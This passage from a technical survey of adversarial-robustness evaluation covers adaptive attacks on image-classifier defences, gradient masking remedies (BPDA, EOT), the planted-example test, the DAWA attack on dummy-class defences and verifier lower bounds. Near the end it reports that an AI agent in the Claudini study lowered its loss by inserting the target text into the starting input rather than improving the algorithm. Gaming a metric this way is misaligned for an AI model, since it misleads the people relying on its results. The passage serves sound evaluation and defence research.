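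AutoAttack's class limit therefore makes it miss some adversarial examples, but the known effect is at most 0.07 points. The highest-ranked classes seem to account for nearly all the errors such attacks can find, even when there are 999 wrong classes. Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the top 100 did not change MALT's result on the one model tested. The main benefit of better targets was speed, as MALT needs at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack.

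### Why a small drop does not prove a small gap

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports that adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.02 points, and concludes that AutoAttack is sufficient for a reliable estimate. The conclusion may be right for that defence, but the small drop is weak evidence for it because it shows only what one more attack found. The evaluation gap, which is the difference between the measured figure and the true robust accuracy, could be larger.

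MultiTargeted and Auto-PGD both follow the gradients of the same network to search for inputs that raise a wrong logit above the correct one, so they are likely to miss many of the same images. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 images have adversarial examples that no gradient path leads to. Both attacks would miss all 300, and adding the second would not lower the figure, even though the evaluation gap would be at least three percentage points.

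In the 2019 experiments, adding PGD restarts eventually stopped lowering the TRADES model's accuracy. An evaluator who used only PGD could have concluded that 53.70% was close to the model's true robust accuracy, but MultiTargeted broke 63 more images. MultiTargeted's result agrees with AutoAttack's to within one image, which is more reassuring than the PGD plateau because the two attacks use different optimisers and losses. Another kind of attack could still lower the figure.

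Melamed and colleagues found that a network's gradient changes little along a random direction but considerably more along an adversarial one. For an image that AutoAttack had failed to break, the logits also looked less linear than usual along the path to the adversarial example. The researchers suggest that such images are hard to attack because the network is less linear around them. If so, MultiTargeted's guarantee, which assumes linearity, is least relevant to the images that survive.

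Other kinds of tests provide more useful evidence. On the models of Rebuffi and colleagues, the gradient-free Square Attack found almost no adversarial examples that other attacks had missed. Rebuffi and colleagues also plotted the loss around two test images for three models, and the surfaces were smooth. These results make severe gradient masking unlikely for their models, but they don't measure the size of the gap.

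### Other ways to vary the loss

Several other attacks also avoid relying on one surrogate loss. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, switch between losses during a single run of PGD. Each loss has its own weaknesses, and switching can move the search away from a point where one of them has stopped making progress. The table compares their method with MultiTargeted and two others that they describe:

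| Attack | What it maximises | When the loss changes |
|---|---|---|
| MultiTargeted | One logit difference | Between runs |
| Alternating PGD | Several surrogate losses in turn | During each run |
| MD attack | One of the margin loss's two terms, then both | Halfway through each run |
| GAMA-PGD | The margin loss plus the distance from the clean outputs | Gradually, as the second term fades out |

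When one logit has a much larger gradient than the other, it determines the direction of the search. The MD attack addresses this by swapping the roles of the two logit terms at the next restart.

Antoniou and colleagues tested 25 models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and alternating the losses beat every single-loss version of PGD on all of them. On CIFAR-10 it also beat each of AutoAttack's three white-box attacks run alone, and it beat GAMA-PGD and the MD attack in most cases. These comparisons used 100 steps and no restarts, so they show which attack is best in one short run. The best attack in such a run may still break few images that a full ensemble has missed.

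Another approach is to improve the starting points. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) criticises AutoAttack for needing a massive number of iterations. It proposes Adaptive Auto Attack, which chooses starting directions based on perturbations that have already caused errors. In the archived leaderboard, this attack lowered one entry from 70.08% to 69.71%. That drop of 37 images is almost three times the largest drop from the MultiTargeted hybrid, but the entry combines two networks, so it is only loosely comparable with the eleven single networks.

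With so many candidates, evaluators also need a way to decide which attacks are worth adding. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) proposes a greedy rule. If $Q$ is the performance of an ensemble $\mathbb{A}$ on a set of labelled images, the rule adds the attack $\mathcal{A}$ and number of steps $t$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q(\mathbb{A} \oplus \langle \mathcal{A}, t\rangle) - Q(\mathbb{A})}{t},$$

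which is the improvement per step. An attack that breaks 30 more images in 100 steps comes before one that breaks 40 more in 1,000. The process ends when no attack improves the ensemble or the next one would exceed the step limit. The choice depends on the classifier used to build the ensemble, so an attack that adds nothing there may still be useful against a different defence.

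## Building an adaptive attack for a particular defence

AutoAttack and MultiTargeted search every model for a perturbation that raises a wrong class's logit above the correct class's. This works well on ordinary networks with adversarial training, but it can fail if a defence processes the image before classifying it, adds randomness, rejects suspicious inputs or gives its outputs an unusual meaning. Evaluating such a defence requires an adaptive attack.

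One defence compresses every image as a JPEG file before classifying it. Auto-PGD cannot compute a gradient through the compression, so Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, ran it on the network without the compression and tested the resulting images on the full defence. Accuracy on 100 images was 51% with the cross-entropy loss and 70% with the DLR loss. When they adapted the attack to the full defence, accuracy fell to 1%.

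### Checks that expose a weak attack

Some results are impossible, or at least very unlikely, if an attack works properly. Athalye and colleagues listed most of these checks in 2018:

| Change to the attack | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the limit on the budget | Accuracy falls to zero | The attacker can replace the image with a picture of another class |
| Increase the budget | Accuracy falls clearly | A larger budget allows more perturbations, including all the earlier ones |
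| Add more steps | Accuracy hardly changes | The search should already have converged |
| Use one step instead of many | Accuracy rises or stays the same | A search with many steps can correct its course |
| Try 100,000 random perturbations | No new images break | A gradient search should find errors that are common enough to hit by chance |

AutoAttack's warning automates one more check, the comparison with a black-box attack.

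Researchers can misread these results. A paper proposing a defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, and cited the steep fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence against gradient masking. But at that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey square, which limits true robust accuracy to about 10%. Tramèr and colleagues therefore concluded that the defence must be disrupting the gradients.

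To check convergence, Pintor and colleagues record the best loss the attack has reached at each step. If 1% or more of the total improvement came in the last ten steps, the attack needs more steps or a different step size. An ensemble of networks on CIFAR-10 shows how much this can matter. Its developers had trained the networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and tested them with only ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages:

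| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Published evaluation, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs | 7% |
| Adding the B&B attack | 5% |
| Repeating the B&B attack | 0% |

Steps beyond 250 made no difference, so PGD had converged, but the 10% figure was still far too high. An attack that passes the convergence check may therefore still miss many adversarial examples. The B&B attack instead starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

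A simple programming choice can also hide successful attacks. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used Python libraries returned the last point of the search, even if an earlier point fooled the model and the last one did not.

The unlimited-budget check can raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD without a budget on ten images for each of six published models. The attack failed on some images for every model, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. For one model, whose accuracy at the normal budget was 90%, it failed on all ten images, which is a serious warning. For each of the other five, it failed on two to five images. One of these was the network trained with extra unlabelled photographs, yet the hybrid evaluation lowered its accuracy by only 0.06 points. An unlimited search may get stuck far from the original image, in a region that an attack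 with a budget of 8/255 never enters.

### Planting adversarial examples

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more direct test of an attack. The defended network is modified so that each test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, and the developers' own attack is then run on it. If the attack misses these examples, its failure on the original network is poor evidence of robustness.

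For each image $x$, the test works as follows:

1. Sample some points well inside the allowed region, at a distance of less than $\xi\epsilon$ from $x$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 1. Add $x$ itself to this inner set. Sample other points at a distance of exactly $\epsilon$.
2. Run all the points through the network up to its last layer and record that layer's inputs.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the inner points and one for the boundary points. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly.
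4. Attack the new two-class network, starting from $x$.

Every boundary point is a valid adversarial example because it is within the budget and has a different class from $x$. The earlier layers stay the same, so anything in them that hinders the attack on the real network should hinder it here too. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 95%. A random search with about the same number of tries shows whether the test is too easy.

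Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, each broken either by a later attack or by the team itself. The original evaluations of 11 defences failed the test. One scored 4% because a bug in the handling of batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs, made the network behave differently during the attack. Fixing the bug and using 75 attack steps instead of 20 raised the score to 100%. The revised attack lowered the defence's robust accuracy from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

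Defences with a detector need two tests. In the regular test, the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts, and in the inverted test, one that it rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both. For one detector, the original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. Zimmermann and colleagues designed an attack that also imitated the network's internal response to a normal image, which scored 99% and lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

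Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move the model away from its predicted label rather than the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not detect this flaw because the two-class network classifies every unaltered image correctly. In the other, the test was too easy, because random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

A failed test is therefore more informative than a pass. Even among the 13 attacks that had broken a defence, four failed the test, which suggests that a stronger attack could lower those defences' robustness figures further.

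### Gradient masking and its remedies

A failed check may be due to a bug or too few steps, but in many defences the cause is gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from a defence's design, and distinguish three forms:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defence uses an operation without a useful slope, such as rounding, or because its calculations are numerically unstable.
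- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run because the defence is random.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** become too small or too large to use. They often come from defences that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input.

The standard remedy for shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence applies a preprocessor $g$ to the image and then a classifier $f$. If $g$ changes the image only a little, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker can treat its slope as 1:

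$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

The attack runs the complete defence forwards, including $g$, but skips $g$ when it computes the gradient backwards. For example, suppose $g$ rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth and one value is 0.43. The true gradient is zero, but BPDA uses the classifier's gradient at the rounded value, 0.4. If that gradient indicates that a higher value would help the attack, PGD raises the pixel to 0.461, the limit of a 0.031 budget, and $g$ rounds it to 0.5.

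For other non-differentiable parts, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly in the backward pass. Because the gradients are approximate, the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that also using the replacement in the forward pass made the attack much weaker, and completely ineffective against one defence.

For random defences, the remedy is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. If $t$ is the random transformation of the input, then

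$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)) .$$

An attack on a randomised defence has to average over the randomness at every step. One such defence mixes the input with randomly chosen images. Its developers ran several separate attacks, averaged the finished perturbations, and measured about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the random mixtures at each step and measured 43.9%, close to the 42.5% for the same network without the defence.

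Attacks on some defences need both BPDA and averaging over randomness. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. With BPDA alone, Tramèr and colleagues measured 35% accuracy for a normally trained version and 50% for an adversarially trained one. Averaging over 40 random deletions at each step lowered these figures to 15% and 32%. The same type of network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net appears to have made the adversarially trained network less robust.

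Attacking a defence that runs an optimisation loop $g$ on the image needs a third technique, reparameterisation. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is a differentiable function whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attack can then search over $z$ and bypass the loop.

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, choosing papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks reduced four of these to 0% accuracy and two to 5% and 9%, but only partly broke the seventh, which kept 55% on MNIST. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, consistent with its developers' claims.

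BPDA and EOT remain effective. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports an attack on images of web-shop pages that combines the two methods where needed. The attack lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% for a defence that used JPEG compression, and from 39.6% to 12.1% for one that added random noise.

### A working procedure

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some form of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues selected 13 defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and broke all of them. Almost all the developers had tried an adaptive evaluation, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without tailoring it to the new one. The researchers needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own. They worked in roughly four stages:

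1. **Understand the defence.** Read the paper and the code, and work out what the model does when it classifies an image. The theory that motivated the defence may not matter.
2. **Find the weakest part.** One defence combined three networks, four scoring terms and a detector. Only one of the four terms differed much between classes, and attacking it lowered the classifier's accuracy to below 5%.
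3. **Choose a simple loss that matches success.** A higher loss should always mean a stronger attack. Otherwise even a perfect search can end at an image that the model still classifies correctly.
4. **Optimise the loss properly.** Use enough steps and restarts, try a different kind of search if one gets stuck, and use what the failures reveal to improve the attack.

The defence based on error-correcting codes shows why it helps to read a defence's source code. It gives each class a string of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each digit. The model then chooses the class whose string is closest to the predictions. The developers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

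Tramèr and colleagues found that the code squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, converted the results into probabilities and took another logarithm to compute the loss. These steps were numerically unstable, which ruined the gradients. They removed the squeezing step and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss, and accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes five times and accepted a success at any step of the attack, which lowered accuracy to below 5%.

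The other defence had no obvious gradient masking, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. It combines an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained detector for each class. If the classifier predicts "dog", the defence rejects the image unless the dog detector accepts it.

The developers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes. But the defence uses only the detector for the predicted class. If the classifier predicted "dog" while the attack was raising the truck detector's score, the loss increased but the defence still rejected the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time, steered the classifier towards predicting it and then raised the score of that class's detector. With the detectors set to reject 5% of normal images, robust accuracy fell from 30%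 to 11%. A similar change lowered the robust accuracy of another version of the defence from 55% to 37%.

These figures are still upper bounds, but there is more reason to trust them. The defence is simple, and doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

### An attack on dummy classes

A mismatch between the loss and real success also explains a large error from 2026. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined a defence that gives every real class a dummy partner. With $C$ real classes, the network has $2C$ logits, and class $i$ is paired with dummy class $i+C$. Training steers unaltered images towards their real class and adversarial images towards its dummy. The network then converts any dummy answer back into the matching real class, so "dummy cat" counts as "cat".

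The standard condition for a successful attack is a positive margin loss:

$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y > 0 .$$

For this defence, that condition is too weak. Raising the dummy logit $z_{y+C}$ satisfies it, but the final answer stays the same. A real success must beat both members of the correct pair:

$$\max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+C\}} z_i \;-\; \max(z_y,\, z_{y+C}) > 0 .$$

Suppose the correct class is cat and the other dummy logits are low:

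| Image | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Standard condition | Corrected condition | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −4 | Cat |
| After a standard attack | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | +2 | −2.5 | Cat |
| After a successful attack | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | +1 | +0.5 | Dog |

An evaluator who counted successes by the standard condition would include the harmless change in the second row and report a robust accuracy that was too low. Scoring the final answer avoids this, but a standard attack still uses its budget to move images into the dummy class, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. Yu and colleagues found this problem with AutoAttack.

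Their attack, DAWA, lowers both logits in the correct pair. If $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\tilde z$ is the list of logits divided by the gap between the two largest, it maximises

$$\hat L = \alpha\, \ell(\tilde z,\, y) + (1-\alpha)\, \ell(\tilde z,\, y+C), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+C})}} .$$

Dividing by the gap keeps the gradient usable when the logits are very large, much as the DLR loss does. The weight $\alpha$ directs the attack at whichever of the two logits is higher. With $c = 2$, the second row of the example gives $\alpha \approx 0.02$, so the attack works almost entirely on lowering the dummy logit. If the two logits are equal, each gets half the weight. A very large $c$ would make the attack switch abruptly between them, which Yu and colleagues found worked less well than a smooth change.

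They tested the defence with three kinds of adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255. The longer version of DAWA also targets individual wrong classes. All figures are in per cent:

| Dataset | Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 88.81 | 58.61 | 32.01 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 80.65 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 |
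| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 89.51 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 70.71 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 56.73 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency | 72.29 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 |

On the first model, DAWA got below AutoAttack's figure in only three steps, so AutoAttack fell short because of its goal rather than a lack of computation. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different results for this model, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the longer DAWA, but the drop is about 30 points in both sets of results.

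A dummy-class network can meet all three of RobustBench's conditions. It might also fail to trigger AutoAttack's warning. If Square Attack is also set to push any logit above the correct one, its images will end up in the same dummy class as those from the gradient-based attacks, and it will break few extra images.

### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied. Later research has automated parts of designing them.

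Pintor and colleagues link each of six common failures to a remedy. If the gradient is zero, for example, the evaluator applies BPDA, and if predictions are unstable, EOT. They tested the procedure on defences that others had already broken, using 100 images for each. The table compares six of them with Auto-PGD (accuracy in per cent):

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | After the remedies |
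|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector based on noise and distance | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Detector with a rejection class | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

On four of the six, the better version of Auto-PGD came within two points of the repaired attack or beat it. Tailoring the attack made the most difference for JPEG compression and random transformations, the defences for which BPDA and EOT were designed. But the hardest remedies, designing a new loss or a good substitute for a troublesome component, still required a person, and Pintor and colleagues say they are not easy to automate.

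*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a framework that screens models for gradient masking and then selects from more than 50 existing attacks. The screen was correct in 92% of the cases where it flagged masking, but that figure does not measure how many masked models it missed. The existing attacks also may not include one with the right loss for a new defence.

AI agents can write a new attack for each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the budget. The agent breaks a defence if it lowers accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy.

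Their agent worked in four stages. It first got the defence to run, then made it differentiable, tried a single gradient step and finally built a full PGD attack. The best model in this early version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed them for the following numbers of real defences:

| Stage | Defences, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Running the defence | 31 |
| Making it differentiable | 22 |
| Single-step attack | 13 |
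| Full attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, often because the original code was awkward to convert. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Other failures involved the central problem of an adaptive attack. In one case, the agent replaced the gradient of a non-differentiable component with the sum of the input pixels, which was nonzero but useless for guiding the attack. When a defence's obfuscated gradients misled PGD, the agent never found the right remedy.

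Results improved quickly. In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and a combination of agents broke 37%. On the simplified defences, the combination reached 87%. These results date from 2025, and current agents can probably do better. A score of 100% is not a realistic target, because the benchmark includes some adversarial training. For example, the network with 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% under AutoAttack would count as broken only if an attack lowered its accuracy below 44.85%. An agent can also pass the benchmark's threshold while leaving the measured accuracy far above the true robust accuracy.

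Agents have also begun to design new attack algorithms, though so far the evidence comes from attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that develop algorithms for finding an input that makes a language model produce a randomly chosen text. GPT-5.5's best algorithm reached a loss of 1.06, compared with 1.70 for the strongest existing method after automatic tuning. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 had also put the target text into the starting input, which lowered the loss without improving the algorithm. The researchers excluded that result and told the agent not to pursue the idea.

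The dummy-class defence shows that the 2020 claim still holds for fixed sets of attacks, but the claim is too strong if it means that every adaptive attack needs a human designer. People still have to check that the agent has the right goal. An agent that used the standard success condition on a dummy-class network could search very efficiently and still miss most of the adversarial examples.

Using an agent adds little risk to an evaluation, because anyone can check the altered images it produces. In the early *AutoAdvExBench* experiments, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

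## Estimating how far the figure lies above the truth

Stronger attacks have shown that many published robustness figures were too high, but they don't show how much further the lowest known figure could fall. An evaluator can put an upper bound on this evaluation gap only by proving that some of the surviving images have no adversarial example.

### A lower bound to set beside the upper one

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network classifies an image correctly under every allowed perturbation. The share of test images for which it succeeds is the certified lower bound, $L$. If attack $A$ leaves an accuracy of $R_A$ on the same images, the true robust accuracy $R$ lies between the two:

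$$L \le R \le R_A, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_A - R \le R_A - L .$$

Suppose a verifier proves 400 of 1,000 images safe, and the network misclassifies 550, either before or after the attack. The other 50 are undecided. Robust accuracy is then between 40% and 45%, so the attack's figure of 45% is at most five points too high. Evaluators can combine verifiers, as they do attacks, by counting an image as proved safe if any verifier proves it.

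*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) distinguishes complete from incomplete verifiers. Given enough time, a complete verifier takes every image and either proves it safe or finds an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier replaces the exact set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler set. If the larger set contains no error, the image is safe. If it contains one, the image stays undecided, because the network may never make that error. Complete verifiers usually run with a time limit, so they leave some images undecided too, but a longer limit lets them decide more.

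### A toy network with a hidden error

Suppose the attacker controls a single number $d$ between −0.9 and 0.9, and the network's margin is

$$m(d) = 1 + d - 6\max(0,\ d - 0.5).$$

The margin is the margin loss with its sign reversed, so a negative value means misclassification.

The unaltered input is at $d = 0$, where the margin is 1 and increases with $d$. Gradient descent on the margin therefore moves left and stops at $d = -0.9$, where the margin is 0.1. The network is still correct there, so an evaluator who relied on this attack would count the input as robust.

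The network has one ReLU, which is off when $d$ is below 0.5 and on when it is above. A complete verifier can check the two linear pieces separately:

| ReLU | Range of $d$ | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | −0.9 to 0.5 | $1 + d$ | 0.1, at $d = -0.9$ |
| On | 0.5 to 0.9 | $4 - 5d$ | −0.5, at $d = 0.9$ |

A straight line is lowest at one end of its range, so checking the ends is enough. The network misclassifies every input with $d$ above 0.8.

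Descent finds the error only if it starts above 0.5. A uniformly random start lands there with probability $0.4/1.8$, about 22%, and at least one of ten restarts does with probability $1 - (7/9)^{10}$, about 92%. Ten restarts would therefore still miss the error on about one such input in twelve. Checking every piece always finds the error, but exact verification is NP-hard, and the number of pieces can double with each extra ReLU.

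An incomplete verifier avoids this growth. With a budget of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the network is robust, and its lowest margin is 0.3, at $d = -0.7$. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each part of the formula separately. The term $1 + d$ is at least 0.3, and the term subtracted from it is at most 1.2, so the margin is at least −0.9. This bound is valid but too loose to prove robustness, because no single value of $d$ produces both extremes.

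A linear relaxation does better by replacing the ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. Between −0.7 and 0.7, the line $(d + 0.7)/7$ meets this condition, so

$$m(d) \ \ge\ 1 + d - \tfrac{6}{7}(d + 0.7) \ =\ 0.4 + \tfrac{d}{7} \ \ge\ 0.3 .$$

This proves that the input is safe. With a single ReLU the relaxation gives the exact minimum, but in a deep network the small errors from each ReLU accumulate.

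### Encoding a ReLU as a yes-or-no choice

Tjeng and colleagues built a complete verifier by writing the network as a mixed-integer linear programme, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU with input $x$ and output $y$, and suppose $x$ can range from a negative value $l$ to a positive value $u$. They add a variable $a$, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off, and require

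$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a = 0$, the first and third constraints force $y = 0$. If $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $y = x$. In the toy network with a budget of 0.9, $x$ is $d - 0.5$, $l$ is −1.4 and $u$ is 0.4. The two values of $a$ give the two rows of the table.

The solver then uses branch and bound to look for an allowed input that gives a wrong class a higher logit than the correct one. It first lets each $a$ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear relaxation. If the relaxed problem has no solution, the image is safe. Otherwise the solver picks one $a$, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and 1 in another, and repeats the process on both.

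If $l$ is at least 0 or $u$ is at most 0, the ReLU cannot switch within the budget and needs no whole-number variable. Tight limits therefore make verification much faster, because they rule out switching for more ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues first calculate the limits with interval arithmetic, then use slower linear programmes only for ReLUs that might still switch. Their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image on one MNIST network. When they replaced the separate limits $l$ and $u$ with a single symmetric limit, the average rose to 4,598 seconds.

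The number of ReLUs that can switch affects solving time more than the total number does. In a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, an average of only 1,906 might switch at a budget of 8/255, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on just 0.31% of images. The solver ran out of time on 16% of images for an MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs. More than half of those ReLUs might switch, and the solver could not rule out any of the nine wrong classes in advance.

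### How many adversarial examples PGD missed

For one MNIST network at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the other 95.62% safe. This was the first exact robust accuracy for an MNIST classifier at that budget. PGD had found errors on only 4.11%, so it missed 27 of the 10,000 images. Verifying the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

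The table gives results for nine networks, converted to robust accuracy in per cent. A range means that the solver left some images undecided:

| Dataset and budget | Network | PGD | True value | Points by which PGD is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small convolutional | 95.89 | 95.62 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Small convolutional | 90.46 | 89.32 | 1.14 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small convolutional | 77.30 | 74.21 | 3.09 |
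| MNIST, 0.4 | Small convolutional | 60.78 | 51.02 | 9.76 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large convolutional | 80.30 | 75.81–75.88 | 4.42–4.49 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Fully connected, 400 ReLUs | 90.97 | 90.26 | 0.71 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Fully connected, 500 ReLUs | 88.49 | 69.19–85.64 | 2.85–19.30 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small convolutional | 51.77 | 49.80–50.16 | 1.61–1.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Residual | 23.48 | 22.40–22.71 | 0.77–1.08 |

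The four small convolutional MNIST networks have the same architecture, but each was trained for a different budget. PGD's error grows from a quarter of a point to almost ten points as the budget increases.

Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD with a single random start nearly always succeeded on images that needed only a small perturbation, but its success rate fell sharply when the smallest harmful perturbation was almost as large as the budget. They suggest that few starting points lead to an error in such cases. A developer could exploit this by training a network so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the budget, which would make it look robust to PGD.

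Better gradients recover some of the missed examples. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, strengthened PGD by aiming at the second most likely class and by replacing ReLUs with a smooth function when computing gradients. On an MNIST network with an exact robust accuracy of 52.40%, this lowered the measured figure from 54.96% to 54.09%. The remaining gap of 1.69 points may be partly because the attack used only 50 gradient computations on this network, but the researchers also suspect causes they had not identified.

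These results measure the gap for PGD, not for AutoAttack or a hybrid evaluation. Measuring it for AutoAttack requires a model with both an AutoAttack figure and a good certified lower bound.

### A leaderboard model with a gap of at most 0.40 points

RobustBench accepts verifiably robust models, and its CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes one by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. At the standard budget of 8/255, it has a certified lower bound of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. The 10,000 test images divide as follows:

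| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack | 5,527 |
| Broken by AutoAttack | 1,209 |
| Undecided | 40 |
| Proved safe | 3,224 |

AutoAttack's figure is therefore at most 0.40 points too high. The error may be smaller, because some of the 40 undecided images may be safe even though interval arithmetic could not prove it. Zhang and colleagues had measured 34.29% with 200 steps of PGD, which was between 1.65 and 2.05 points too high. AutoAttack removed at least four fifths of that error.

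The network is easy to verify because its training made it so. Interval arithmetic follows the midpoint $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each unit's range through the network. A layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

and a ReLU then sets any negative end of a range to zero. The last layer yields a guaranteed lowest margin $\underline m$ for each wrong class. Training minimises

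$$\kappa \cdot \text{loss on the clean image} \;+\; (1 - \kappa)\cdot \text{loss computed from } \underline m .$$

Interval bounds are very loose early on, which can make training unstable. Zhang and colleagues therefore start with a tighter linear relaxation and gradually switch to interval bounds.

The price is clean accuracy, which is only 44.73%. The adversarially trained network with extra unlabelled photographs has 89.69%, and 59.53% under AutoAttack. A version of the verifiable network that gave more weight to clean images had better clean accuracy, but its bounds were further apart (all figures in per cent):

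| Final weight $\kappa$ on clean images | Clean accuracy | PGD | Proved | Distance between bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the leaderboard model) | 44.73 | 34.29 | 32.24 | 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 54.53 | 34.26 | 30.45 | 3.81 |

The second network's accuracy under PGD is almost the same as the first's, so the gap is wider almost entirely because its proved accuracy is lower. Either the proofs are looser or PGD misses more adversarial examples on that network, and the two bounds alone are not enough to tell which.

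A proof can also settle a comparison that attack figures alone cannot. AutoAttack's figure for the dummy-class defence was far above the verifiable network's 32.64%, but the adaptive attack DAWA lowered it to 29.52%. That is below the 32.24% proved for the verifiable network, so if both figures refer to the full test set, the verifiable network is more robust and no future attack can reverse that order.

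### Why the strongest models have no such proof

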